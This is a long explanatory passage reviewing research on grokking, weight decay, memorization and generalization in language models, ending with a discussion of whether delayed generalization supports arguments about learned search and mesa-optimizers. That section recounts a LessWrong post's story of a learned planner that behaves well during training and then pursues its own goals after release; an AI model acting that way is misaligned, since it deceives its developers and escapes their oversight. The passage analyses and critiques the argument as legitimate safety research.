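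To check whether any division of the pairs would give such a lag, they divided each set at random 1,000 times without changing the size of either group. They called a lag significant if fewer than about 5% of the random divisions gave one at least as long. Five of the six phenomena showed a significant lag in at least two runs. In eight of the 13 significant runs, none of the random divisions gave a lag as long as the real one.

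The 35- and 130-million-parameter models also generally learned the exposed pairs first. On most phenomena, the smallest model reached 80% on unexposed pairs before the largest did. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that a small model has to find general patterns sooner because it has less capacity. But they trained the largest model with half the learning rate, which could also explain the difference.

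Most of BLiMP's 67 phenomena were excluded before this test. The models did well almost at once on 19 and never reached 80% on 27. Others had no short phrase that captured the error, too few exposed pairs, or unexposed pairs that stayed below 80%. None of these filters requires the exposed pairs to improve first, so five out of six is a fair result for phenomena of this kind, but it is weak evidence of how common such lags are across grammar. The last filter may even have removed some of the longest lags, since it excluded phenomena whose unexposed pairs had not caught up by step 2,000.

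### Exposure or word frequency?

The random divisions show that the exposed pairs are unusual in some way, but not that exposure makes them easier. Phrases that appear in a sample of web text tend to consist of common words, and the random divisions did not match the groups for word frequency.

The paper's figures suggest that this matters. For one run, it lists accuracies that match those of the unexposed pairs. On the first determiner set, accuracy at step 200 was 17%. A model that hadn't learned the rule would get about half the pairs right. This one most likely did worse because it favored the more common form of the noun. If "this" never comes before a certain noun in 200 million tokens, that form of the noun is probably rare, and the wrong form will often be the more common one.

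Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, tested the effect of frequency directly by training BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on Wikipedia. In natural sentences, BERT chose the wrong verb form 3.3% of the time when the subject and verb had occurred together in training and 8.8% when they had not. In nonsense sentences built by combining subjects, verbs and contexts freely, the two error rates were closer, at 15.6% and 17.6%. The researchers then retrained BERT many times while controlling how often 60 verbs appeared. Errors fell as a verb became more frequent and rose when the competing form was the more frequent one. These models were fully trained, whereas a model 200 steps into training has had far less chance to learn anything that could override word frequency.

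The way pairs are classed as exposed makes the lag even harder to interpret. A pair counts as exposed even if its phrase appears only near the end of training, long after the model has started to get the pair right. It also counts if only the phrase from the ungrammatical sentence appears. For example, "student perform" occurs in correct text such as "we watched the student perform", but memorizing it would not help the model recognize that "The student perform" is wrong as a sentence.

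The first subject–verb set shows how much the timing matters. In what seems to be the same run, the exposed pairs had reached 80% by step 100, while the unexposed pairs were at 54%. By then the model had read only 5% of its training text, so a phrase that occurs once in that text had a 5% chance of having appeared. The training loss was 7.59, so the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 2,000. It had probably learned little beyond which words are common.

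On the other four phenomena with a lag, the unexposed pairs were already at roughly 70% when the exposed pairs reached 80%. Ordinary learning can produce a gap this small. Suppose both groups start at 50%, and the exposed pairs gain 5 points every 100 steps while the unexposed pairs gain 3. The exposed pairs reach 80% at step 600 and the unexposed pairs at step 1,000, a lag of 400 steps, although neither group has stalled or suddenly improved.

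The model improved on the unexposed pairs before it had fitted its training data. Its training loss was still falling, from 4.91 at step 600 to 4.00 at step 2,000, and it was trained on new text throughout. Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue of grokking and contrast it with the long gaps in the original experiments. They also point out that the grammatical rule may have appeared many times in the training text in other phrases. A stronger test would choose phrases at random, delete them from that text, and use the same sentence pairs to compare models trained with and without those phrases.

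### What changed inside the models

Muckatira and colleagues also looked for internal changes during the lag. Their first measure, code length, is the number of bits needed to encode a phrase using the model's predictions:

code length = −sum of log₂(probability of each token)

A phrase of two tokens with probabilities of 1/8 and 1/4 has a code length of 3 + 2 = 5 bits. For the grammatical phrases in unexposed pairs, code length fell mostly during the lag and changed little afterwards. The researchers take this, together with the rise in accuracy, as a sign that the model learned the grammatical pattern during the lag.

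But code length is just the loss on these phrases in bits. The loss on all text also fell fastest early on, with about three quarters of its drop between steps 100 and 2,000 coming before step 600, so the code length of almost any English phrase would probably have fallen on a similar schedule. The researchers also report a better guide to grammar, the difference in log probability between the two sentences of a pair. This difference generally rose over the same period as accuracy, so the gains don't come only from scoring each pair as right or wrong.

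A shorter code also means the model predicts the text better, not that the model has become simpler. The researchers did not measure anything like the parameter norm of each mechanism, which they would need to show that a rule requiring smaller weights had replaced stored phrases.

The second measure uses the model's hidden states. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the state for the ungrammatical sentence from the state for the grammatical one and called the difference a grammatical concept vector. The average vector from the exposed pairs became better at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the unexposed pairs, but it stayed close to chance on the second subject–verb set.

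They then calculated the effective rank of these vectors. It is 2 if the vectors use two directions with equal strength, and about 1.4 if one direction has 90% of the strength and the other 10%. The effective rank was higher after the lag than at step 100 for all five phenomena. In Truong's arithmetic networks, the effective rank of the embedding fell instead.

The two results are compatible because they concern different objects. The difference vector between "sketch" and "sketches" may carry information about that particular word as well as about number, so these vectors could spread out because the model learns more about individual words. A rising rank therefore isn't evidence that the model compressed its knowledge of grammar, but it also doesn't show that the underlying mechanism became less efficient.

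The models' attention also changed. On the first determiner set, one of the 64 attention heads increased the share of its attention that went from the noun to the determiner by 0.81, as a working agreement rule would require. But the researchers didn't run these analyses on the second determiner set, which had no lag and would have been the natural comparison for testing whether any of the changes is related to the lag.

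### Copying from earlier text

Language models also learn to copy. If the name "Anna Kowalska" has occurred once in a text, a model can predict "Kowalska" the next time "Anna" appears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traces this skill to two attention heads working together. The first passes information about each token to the token after it. The second, called an induction head, finds the place where the current token occurred before and raises the logit of whatever came next. This rule is general enough to work even on random tokens.

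Induction heads form abruptly and early in training, and their formation is visible as a bump in the training loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* dates it to roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models Olsson and colleagues studied. Before that, the models rely on how common tokens are and get no benefit from an earlier occurrence of the same text. They therefore gain a general rule suddenly, but without first performing perfectly on the training text.

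Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine when this happens:

updates ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of text sequences in each update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. They trained their own models on a single pass through a billion tokens. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the observed timing, in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, which would be surprising if the change depended on having parameters to spare.

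In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue that a later improvement in copying does resemble grokking. They trained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. In each test, the model read 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and had to produce the remaining six. The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion.

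With B = 512 and C = 1,024, their usual settings, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues puts the first induction heads at about 800 updates, or 0.4 billion tokens. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the basic mechanism was in place long before the surge. The model may have learned only later to use it reliably on a hard test. An answer counts only if all six tokens are right, so a model that gets each token right 70% of the time completes about 12% of the sequences, while one that does so 95% of the time completes 74%. Steady progress on single tokens can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score.

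Lv and colleagues also measured how much easier later tokens in a passage are to predict than earlier ones, because they acknowledge that the loss on ordinary text does not show whether copying has reached its limit. This difference leveled off after about 4,000 updates, and they conclude that the model had by then learned to copy within its training text. But the late gain was on strings of random tokens, which are very different from that text, so it is a gain on an out-of-distribution test, as in structural grokking.

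Their most useful experiment trained models with half, the usual and double the batch size. All of them learned to copy after about 38,000 updates, or roughly 10, 20 and 40 billion tokens respectively. The timing of this late gain therefore seems to have depended more on the number of updates than on the amount of text. Aoyama and colleagues found that smaller batches need more updates before induction heads form, which is another sign that the two teams measured different events. Lv and colleagues see a parallel with Wang and colleagues' finding that a larger world of facts did not change the delay, but that delay was constant in passes through the data, not in updates.

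Regularization gave mixed results. Attention dropout, which randomly switches off part of the model's attention during training, moved the surge from 15 to 10 billion tokens. Weight decay of 0.1 improved the final accuracy. The theory of circuit efficiency suggests that it should also bring the surge forward, but Lv and colleagues do not report that it did.

### Next-character prediction

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Grokking and the Geometry of Circuit Formation*, state that grokking occurs in language models that predict the next character. Their paper on delayed robustness describes the experiment, in which they trained a 12-layer GPT model on Shakespeare for more than 370,000 steps without weight decay. This was very different from ordinary pretraining, because Shakespeare's works contain so little text that the model must have gone through them many times.

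The late improvement was again in robustness to altered inputs, not in ordinary test accuracy, so the experiment does not show a language model memorizing its text and later learning to predict new text. The researchers altered the inputs by slightly shifting the lists of numbers that represent characters inside the model, so the altered inputs do not correspond to any text a person could type. A 12-layer model became robust sooner than a 6-layer one.

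### Sudden learning without memorization

Models can also learn grammar suddenly in pretraining, without a memorization phase. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models on books and Wikipedia and found that the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. First, some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, accuracy on BLiMP began to rise.

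To test whether the first change was needed for the second, Chen and colleagues added a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. BLiMP accuracy no longer rose suddenly, and after 100,000 steps the average score was 67% instead of 74%. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than the correlations reported by Muckatira and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues call the time between the two changes a "memorization phase", meaning that a measure of the complexity of the model's representations was rising after a long decline. They do not mean that the model had fitted its training data. The training loss was falling steeply during this phase, so the model was getting better at its training task and at grammar at the same time.

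A long plateau with hidden progress can occur without memorization. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers to add neighboring numbers in a sequence using modular arithmetic. Each step used 256 newly generated sequences, so the models had no fixed training set to memorize, and training and test loss were almost identical. The loss still stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, even though training used no weight decay.

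During the plateau, the model's attention gradually moved to the right numbers, much as the rotation rule forms unseen in Nanda and colleagues' networks. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on those numbers by 10 from the start of training, the model learned the task sooner. When they halved that attention instead, the plateau lasted much longer.

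## Does circuit efficiency explain generalization in large models?

None of the pretraining studies measured how much parameter norm a mechanism inside the model needs, so they cannot show directly whether circuit efficiency matters in pretraining. But the theory depends on conditions that researchers can check, and most of these fail in ordinary pretraining. They come closer to holding when a model trains on the same text many times with strong weight decay.

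### Many mechanisms instead of two

Varma and colleagues expect circuits, efficiency and learning speed to matter in realistic tasks too, but they do not expect the same sharp change. In modular addition, test accuracy jumps because no circuits fall between the memorizing and generalizing ones. A language model needs many kinds of circuit, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic. These probably vary widely in efficiency and in how fast the model learns them, so any gains would be spread over training.

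Efficiency is also harder to define in a language model. The two circuits in modular addition can be compared because each can fit all the training data by itself. A spelling circuit and an arithmetic circuit help predict different words, and neither can predict the whole training text. Efficiency can be compared only between circuits that do the same task, such as one that stores the sums in the training text and one that computes them.

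Varma told Filan that norm may not be the only thing circuits compete over. They might also compete for a limited number of parameters, or differ in how well they withstand interference from other circuits. Training could then favor a general rule because it uses fewer parameters, even with no penalty on large weights.

For weight decay to replace memorization with a rule in a large model, the model would have to fit repeated training data and have two separate ways of predicting it. The weight decay would also have to be strong enough to matter, and training would have to last long enough for it to take effect.

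### Has the model fitted data that it keeps seeing?

In ordinary pretraining, a model's average loss is about the same on training text as on similar new text, though it can still memorize particular passages. Morris and colleagues tested whether the loss on a passage could be used to tell if the passage was in the training data. When they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19 million passages of 64 tokens, or less than one token per parameter, their test scored 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With 171 million passages, about 7 tokens per parameter, the score fell to 0.55. OLMoE was trained on more than 700 tokens per parameter, and at such ratios their formula predicts a score of 0.5.

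Morris and colleagues also compared models trained on datasets of different sizes. Models trained on larger datasets memorized more, until they reached their capacity. Performance on unseen text was poor around that point and improved quickly with more data. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, and so learns general patterns.

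This explanation relies on the model's limited capacity and needs no penalty on large weights. If limited capacity pushes a model to learn rules, extra parameters should weaken that push. Under circuit efficiency they need not, because the penalty depends on the norm of the weights, not their number.

The situation is different when models train on repeated data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text over and over. They did this because computing power for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by about 3%.

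By a rough calculation, the largest models in the study were overparameterized. Kim and colleagues estimate that the lowest loss a single model could reach on this dataset is 3.43, or about 4.9 bits per token. The text therefore contains around 1 billion bits that even a good model cannot predict. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 300 million parameters could store about that much, and one with 1.4 billion could store five times as much.

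With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes made these models worse on new text. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which two models were trained on only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. By the same estimate, the larger model had more than 20 times the capacity needed to store that text. Validation loss was lowest after about five passes, and by pass 32 it had risen by more than 2.7.

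Validation loss could still fall after a rise like this. In Power and colleagues' division run, it also rose for a long time before it fell, and 32 passes are few compared with the thousands in arithmetic experiments. But neither of these studies reports a recovery.

### What do spare parameters change?

Song and Ye studied the effect of model size by timing memorization and generalization separately in two-layer transformers trained with a weight decay of 1. They measured generalization time as the number of epochs a network needed to reach 99% validation accuracy on modular division. To measure memorization time, they trained the same network on an equal amount of random data, which has no rule to find, and counted the epochs to 99% training accuracy.

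Song and Ye also estimated that these networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. This is far below the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues found, perhaps partly because Song and Ye trained with strong weight decay and dropout, which make storage harder.

Memorizing time depended almost entirely on how much of this capacity the data filled:

memorizing time = 12.068 × exp(11.109 × share of capacity filled)

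Take division modulo 113, with half the table in training. That is 6,328 equations. Specifying a random answer takes about 6.85 bits, so memorizing them all takes about 43,300 bits, and a network with 55,200 parameters has just enough capacity. The fitted formulas give these times for two larger networks:

| Parameters | Share of capacity filled | Memorizing time | Generalizing time |
|---|---|---|---|
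| 110,400 | 50% | 3,100 epochs | 240 epochs |
| 552,000 | 10% | 37 epochs | 40 epochs |

With five times as many parameters, the network memorizes 85 times faster but generalizes only six times faster. The smaller network has twice the room it needs to memorize the table, yet it should find the rule long before it could do so. In the larger network, the two times are nearly equal. (Song and Ye fitted a second version of the memorizing formula to a narrower range of networks, and it puts the larger network's memorizing time at 14 epochs, clearly ahead of generalizing.)

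This explains why the smaller networks generalized without a delay. Across ten tables with moduli from 97 to 139, the network size at which all ten repeats began to show a delay closely followed the size at which memorizing became the faster process. The rank correlation was 0.988, though delays typically began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. The formulas also predicted that consistent delays would disappear above a modulus of about 168. But a few network sizes still showed them at 173, 181 and 191, and none did at 193, 197 or 199.

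The method needs recalibration for each training setup. When Song and Ye varied weight decay, they could locate both sizes in only 19 of 42 cases, and the predicted size was typically 2.7 times too large. Many of the delays were also very short. In a sample of networks they retrained on other hardware, the shortest of the ten delays was usually between one and five epochs.

Whether circuit efficiency explains generalization in a large model depends mainly on how much of the model's capacity the data fill. A network with spare capacity is more likely to memorize first, and a general rule then has to replace memorized answers that are already correct. Circuit efficiency describes this situation, but something besides spare capacity, such as weight decay, has to favor the rule. In ordinary pretraining, the data exceed the model's capacity many times over. The formula does not extend that far,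 but the trend suggests that the model learns general patterns first, leaving little memorization for weight decay to remove.

### Memorizing and generalizing side by side

A network can also learn a rule while keeping the answers it has memorized. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer networks on half of a modular addition table, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay or other regularization, a network learned nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and still got nearly every unseen sum right.

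The network used different neurons to solve unseen sums and to recall memorized wrong answers. In some neurons, the weights rose and fell regularly as the input number increased, much as the rotation rule requires, while in others they showed no such pattern. When Doshi and colleagues removed the least regular neurons first, the network stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorized but still got unseen sums right. When they removed the most regular neurons first, it failed on unseen sums but still gave the memorized wrong answers.

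With weight decay added, the network first learned both the rule and the wrong answers, then dropped the wrong answers. Its training accuracy fell from 100% to about 65%, while its test accuracy stayed near 100%. It now gave the correct sum for the corrupted examples, even though its training data had only wrong answers for them. Nearly all the memorizing neurons had turned into generalizing ones.

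Ordinary text also mixes regular patterns, such as grammar, with arbitrary details that no rule predicts, such as a stranger's date of birth. A language model can therefore learn a rule and keep its memorized details, so the presence of one is weak evidence about the other.

Arbitrary details also change what weight decay does. When a rule and a memorizing circuit both give the right answers, the strength of weight decay, α, cancels out of the comparison between them. With an arbitrary detail, the model has to choose between storing it and getting it wrong. Suppose that storing a detail takes 0.1 units of squared norm and lowers the loss on one of D training examples by an amount L. This is worthwhile only if

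L / D > α × ½ × 0.1

Here the weight decay strength α does not cancel. Strong weight decay can remove a detail even though no rule can replace it. If the detail occurs in ten examples instead of one, storing it reduces the loss ten times as much, so the model should still keep it under stronger weight decay.

### Is the penalty on large weights strong enough?

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares standard language models with 1 billion parameters, trained with and without weight decay. One pair of models made a single pass over 96 billion tokens, and another made 96 passes over 1 billion. When all the text was new, weight decay gave no benefit, and the model learned faster without it. When the text was repeated, removing weight decay badly hurt both validation loss and benchmark scores.

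A penalty on large weights is therefore not what makes a model generalize when it sees its text only once. When text repeats, the penalty matters a great deal, and the usual strength is too low. Kim and colleagues searched for the best settings at each model size:

| Parameters | Best number of passes | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
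| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, larger models did better on new text. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, the largest model did worse than the one with 600 million parameters. The best weight decay fell as the dataset grew, but stayed at about 0.8 when the model and dataset grew together.

Other teams found similar results. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the best weight decay rose with the number of passes over the data, reaching 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), a weight decay of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting, and the strongest value tested, 0.5, worked best.

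Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put a number on the effect. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes and described the cost of repetition with an extra term in the loss. In its simplest form the term is

extra loss = c × R × N / U

where N is the number of parameters, U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and c is a constant fitted to the results. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 lowered c by about 70%.

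For Kim and colleagues' 600-million-parameter model, eight passes over 200 million tokens give 7 × 3 = 21 times c. A model with OLMoE's size, data and 1.3 passes gives about 0.0005 times c, roughly 40,000 times less. OLMoE had almost no overfitting for weight decay to correct.

These results broadly agree with circuit efficiency, because weight decay helped most when a model had the room and the opportunity to memorize. The theory also predicts that stronger weight decay should make a model switch from memorizing to a general rule sooner, without changing whether it switches. In repeated pretraining, however, the strength of weight decay affects the model's final performance. The runs with weak weight decay may have been too short for the switch to happen. Or weight decay may help mainly by keeping arbitrary details out of the model, in which case its strength should affect final performance.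 None of these studies identified the circuits involved, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Is there enough time?

We can compare the length of different training runs by multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate and the weight decay. For each unit of this product, weight decay shrinks an unused weight to about 37% of its size.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) studies small networks trained on modular addition and multiplication together. With a learning rate of 0.001, they generalized after about 13,000 steps when weight decay was 1 and about 98,000 when it was 0.1. The product of learning rate, weight decay and number of steps is about 13 in the first case and 10 in the second, so it is fairly stable even though the number of steps is not. Without weight decay, the networks never generalized.

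Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model for about 12,200 steps, which made 16 passes over the data. The learning rate peaked at 0.003 and fell to zero by the end, averaging roughly half the peak. With a weight decay of 1.6, the learning rate times the weight decay, summed over all steps, is about 29. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the total would be 1.8. If language needs a total similar to that for arithmetic, the run at 1.6 was long enough for weight decay to remove memorized answers, but a run of the same length at 0.1 would not be. Nobody has measured the total that language needs, so this is a large assumption.

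The loss curves from these runs look a little like grokking, but the model did not fit its training data long before it improved on new text. Kim and colleagues found that with strong weight decay, validation loss fell slowly at first and then rapidly near the end, when it finally dropped below that of the run with weak weight decay. Training loss followed the same course. The falling learning rate may explain much of the late drop.

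Longer training and stronger weight decay can also harm generalization. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 parameters trained on addition modulo 10 generalized in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% with a weight decay of 0.1, and in none with a weight decay of 1. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes a GPT-2 model, set up to show grokking, that generalized and then lost much of its test accuracy with further training, while its training accuracy stayed almost perfect. Circuit efficiency does not explain why a network would lose the better solution when its training data have not changed.

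### How the main reports compare

The reports that come closest to meeting all the conditions concern arithmetic and invented facts:

| Report | Data repeated | Training data fitted | What was held out | Weight decay used | Mechanism shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, modular addition | Yes | Yes | Other sums | Yes, several strengths | Rotation rule, with the norms of both circuits compared |
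| Doshi and colleagues, addition with wrong answers | Yes | Yes, until weight decay removed the wrong answers | Other sums | None to very strong | Separate memorizing and generalizing neurons |
| Song and Ye, modular division | Yes | Yes, in networks that were large enough | The other half of the table | 1 in the main runs, 0 to 3 in others | None, only the speed of learning |
| Liu and colleagues, handwritten digits | Yes | Yes | Ordinary test images | Yes, several strengths | Effect of the parameter norm, but no circuit |
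| Murty and colleagues, sentence structure | Yes | The loss had levelled off | Sentences with a new structure | Strength not reported | Increasingly tree-like computation |
| Wang and colleagues, combining facts | Yes, over 1,000 passes | Yes | New combinations of facts | 0.03 to 0.3 | Two-hop circuit |
| Li and colleagues, OLMoE | Barely, 1.3 passes | No, by a strict standard | Benchmark questions on related subjects | Effect not tested | Changes in expert pathways, as a correlation |
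| Muckatira and colleagues, small language models | No, mostly new text | No | Sentence pairs whose key phrase was not in training | Effect not tested | Changes in attention and hidden states, as a correlation |
| Kim and colleagues, repeated web text | Yes, 8 to 16 passes in the best runs | Loss still falling near the end | Other web text | 0.8 to 3.2 in the best runs | None |

The circuit-efficiency theory concerns the norms that two circuits need to produce the same logits, and only Varma and colleagues compared these. Wang and colleagues ran the next closest test, but they counted stored facts instead of measuring norm. The pretraining studies either lacked repeated data or did not investigate a mechanism.

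### The best case that the theory carries over

Supporters of the theory can point out that weight decay becomes important in pretraining just when memorization becomes possible. The best weight decay setting rises with the number of parameters and falls as the amount of text grows, as expected if weight decay works against memorization. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay narrows the gap between training and validation loss in models with 1 billion parameters.

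Two studies also provide some evidence about mechanisms. In Doshi and colleagues' networks, weight decay removed the memorizing neurons and kept the rule. Varma and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues' work on transformers that could either look up an answer earlier in the input or store it in their weights. Stored answers eventually replaced the lookup in training without weight decay, but the lookup remained strong when weight decay was used. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains this, because looking up an answer is a general method.

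Size alone does not seem to be an obstacle. Wang and colleagues' largest networks had far more capacity than they needed to memorize their facts, and they still learned to combine them. If developers repeat their data more and use stronger weight decay, they will train large models under conditions closer to those in which the theory has worked.

### The best case against it

Large models generalize well in a single pass without any weight decay, which counts against circuit efficiency as the explanation. In that setting, limited capacity to memorize the data explains most of the same behavior with fewer assumptions. Gradient descent may favor efficient circuits even without weight decay, as Varma and colleagues suppose, but nobody has measured this effect in a large language model.

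The results on repeated text have a simpler explanation too. Weight decay may just keep the model from storing accidental details of the training text. This would lower the loss on new text even if no rule ever replaced a memorized answer. Other ways of discouraging overfitting also help. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that repeated text favors smaller batches, probably because their noisier updates regularize training.

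Developers also have little reason to train long enough to see a grokking-like change. Lovelace and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 500 million unique tokens, using the same amount of compute but varying the number of passes over the data. A model with 2.2 billion parameters that made three passes predicted new text better than one with 700 million parameters that made ten. Each extra pass also did more damage than the one before. Performance might still improve after more passes than they tested, but developers would have to keep training through a long period in which the model gets worse.

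The case against circuit efficiency is stronger for models that see most of their text once. For heavily repeated text the question is open, and an experiment on the scale of Kim and colleagues' could help settle it. Researchers could add two sets of invented facts to the training text, one that follows a hidden rule and one that is random, repeat both equally often, and train models with different strengths of weight decay. If weight decay only prevents models from storing facts, they should forget both sets and do no better on new cases of the rule. If it favors efficient circuits, they should still answer the rule-based facts correctly, begin to answer new cases, and do so with a smaller weight norm.

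## Does delayed generalization show that training favors learned search?

If training favors compact rules over stored answers, it might also favor compact programs that search for ways to reach a goal. This worries some AI safety researchers because the goal might not be the one the developers intended. At least one of them has cited grokking to argue that such a program could suddenly come to control a network's behavior late in training.

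### Networks that search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how a system works rather than what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer compared the options and the cap compares none. Training searches over possible weights, but the trained network may only apply what that search found. If the network itself runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer.

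Training depends only on the network's behavior, so a network could search with an objective that matches the intended one only on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that had learned to reach red things would navigate skillfully to those objects instead of the doors.

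Hubinger and colleagues give compression as one reason to expect mesa-optimizers. A general procedure for finding a path through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a long, complicated one. If training is strongly biased toward short programs, it might produce the general procedure even if the training data contain only one maze. They expect this bias to matter most in tasks like chess, where positions vary enormously but one strategy works for all of them. They name penalties on a network's parameters as one source of the bias, and weight decay is such a penalty.

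They also use a simple formula to argue that varied tasks favor search:

effort per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

Here P is the total training effort, N is the number of situations, x is the network's search effort in each situation, and f(x) is the training effort needed to build such a search. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 20x. With 10 situations the result is 100 − x, which is highest with no search at all. With 100 situations it is 10 + 0.8x, which is highest when all the training effort goes into building a search, giving x = 50.

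But the formula assumes that each situation needs a completely different response. In modular addition, one fixed calculation works for every sum, so a network can generalize without searching. Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might not produce a search algorithm. A penalty on computing time would favor ready-made responses, and gradient descent may fail to reach a search algorithm that helps only when most of its parts are in place.

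### The argument from grokking

In *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, a LessWrong post of December 6, 2022, a writer using the name orthonormal combines the compression argument with the findings of Nanda and Lieberum. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. An agent trains in a richly structured environment until it has memorized the best response to every situation, and training then continues.
2. A mild penalty on complexity still favors simpler networks, although performance is already perfect.
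3. A circuit that notices regularities and makes plans is much simpler than a large store of responses.
4. Such a circuit forms beside the stored responses. At first it agrees with them only in a few easy situations, where it takes control.
5. As the circuit improves, it matches the stored responses in more situations and takes over there too.
6. Training selects the circuit only for matching those responses, so its preferences about anything else are arbitrary.

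The post gives a condition for the takeover in steps 4 and 5:

complexity of the stored responses > complexity of the planner + complexity of specifying when to use it

Suppose each stored response requires 2 units, the planner requires 500, and specifying when to use it requires 100. Replacing 1,000 responses saves 2,000 units and uses 600, but replacing 100 saves only 200. The planner therefore uses more than it saves in the few easy situations where it is supposed to start. The rotation rule has the same problem below the critical dataset size, where it replaces too few stored answers. That rule did form gradually alongside memorized answers, so this obstacle doesn't always prevent learning, but a planner may have more parts that are useless on their own.

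The post ends with a story in which the planner works out how training selects it, behaves well until the developers release the product, and then pursues goals of its own. The story requires a planner far more capable than its task needs. The post supports that idea by analogy with human evolution, and the arithmetic experiments have no bearing on it.

### Replies to the argument

In the main reply under the post, LawrenceC argues that the grokking experiments do not supply a mechanism, because their setups differ materially from language-model training. LawrenceC thinks they hint at the more basic idea that simple solutions that work on new cases often exist, but only work once many parts of a network function together. In this view, weight decay and the built-in tendencies of gradient descent favor these solutions once there is enough data.

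The post's own example is an agent that practices in one environment until it has memorized what to do. Such an agent could meet the conditions for delayed generalization more easily than a model in pretraining, so the difference from language-model training is a weaker objection to this example. But LawrenceC also noted that nearly all the other arguments of this type are older than Nanda's grokking research. The experiments show a compact circuit replacing memorized answers, but they provide no evidence for step 3, the claim that the compact circuit would be a planner.

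When a reader asked online about follow-up experiments on circuit efficiency, including some on larger networks, Shah replied that the team was moving on because the work had taken longer than expected and was less useful for alignment than they had hoped. Shah did not find this very surprising, since research on how deep learning works is only occasionally useful in practice. This is a judgment about research priorities and doesn't affect the argument about planners.

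A post on the Alignment Forum, *inner search processes are not compute efficient*, disputes step 3. It defines search as evaluating multiple candidates and returning the best one. Short programs often work this way, but they can be extremely slow. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it is in order, which takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles for ten different items. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, and the computation it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for better ready-made responses. Gradient descent may therefore produce a loose collection of rules of thumb instead.

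The post also notes that gradient descent favors weights with a small norm, which is not the same as favoring a short program. Varma and colleagues compared the norms of memorized answers and a fixed rule, so their results don't show whether search would need a smaller norm than rules of thumb. According to the post, search might still be favored where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. John Wentworth, another writer on the forum, replied with two more arguments for search, based on its recursive structure and on the existence of heuristics that work for many kinds of problem.

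### Do the late circuits search?

The rotation rule compares candidates only in the way that any network choosing among fixed answers does, by scoring every possible answer and picking the highest. Image classifiers do this too, and Hubinger and colleagues do not generally count them as optimizers. The rule applies the same calculation to every sum and never uses the result of trying one answer to decide what to try next.

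The two-hop circuit performs two lookups in a fixed order. In Wang and colleagues' harder comparison task, long training even made a search unnecessary. If the argument from grokking were right, we would expect almost the opposite.

Some researchers describe the delay itself as a search. According to *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), training searches during the delay for the right subspace (a limited set of directions in which to represent the inputs), which the researchers can calculate before training starts. In this account, training does the searching, as the designer did in the bottle cap example, and the finished network need not search for anything.

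### Finding paths in trees and graphs

A better place to look for learned search is a task that seems to need it. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. The input lists the connections of a 16-node tree in random order, then the goal and the root. The network has to give the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it got 99.7% of paths right on unseen trees.

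The network works backward from the goal:

1. The first layer combines each node with its parent and copies the goal to the position where the network will answer.
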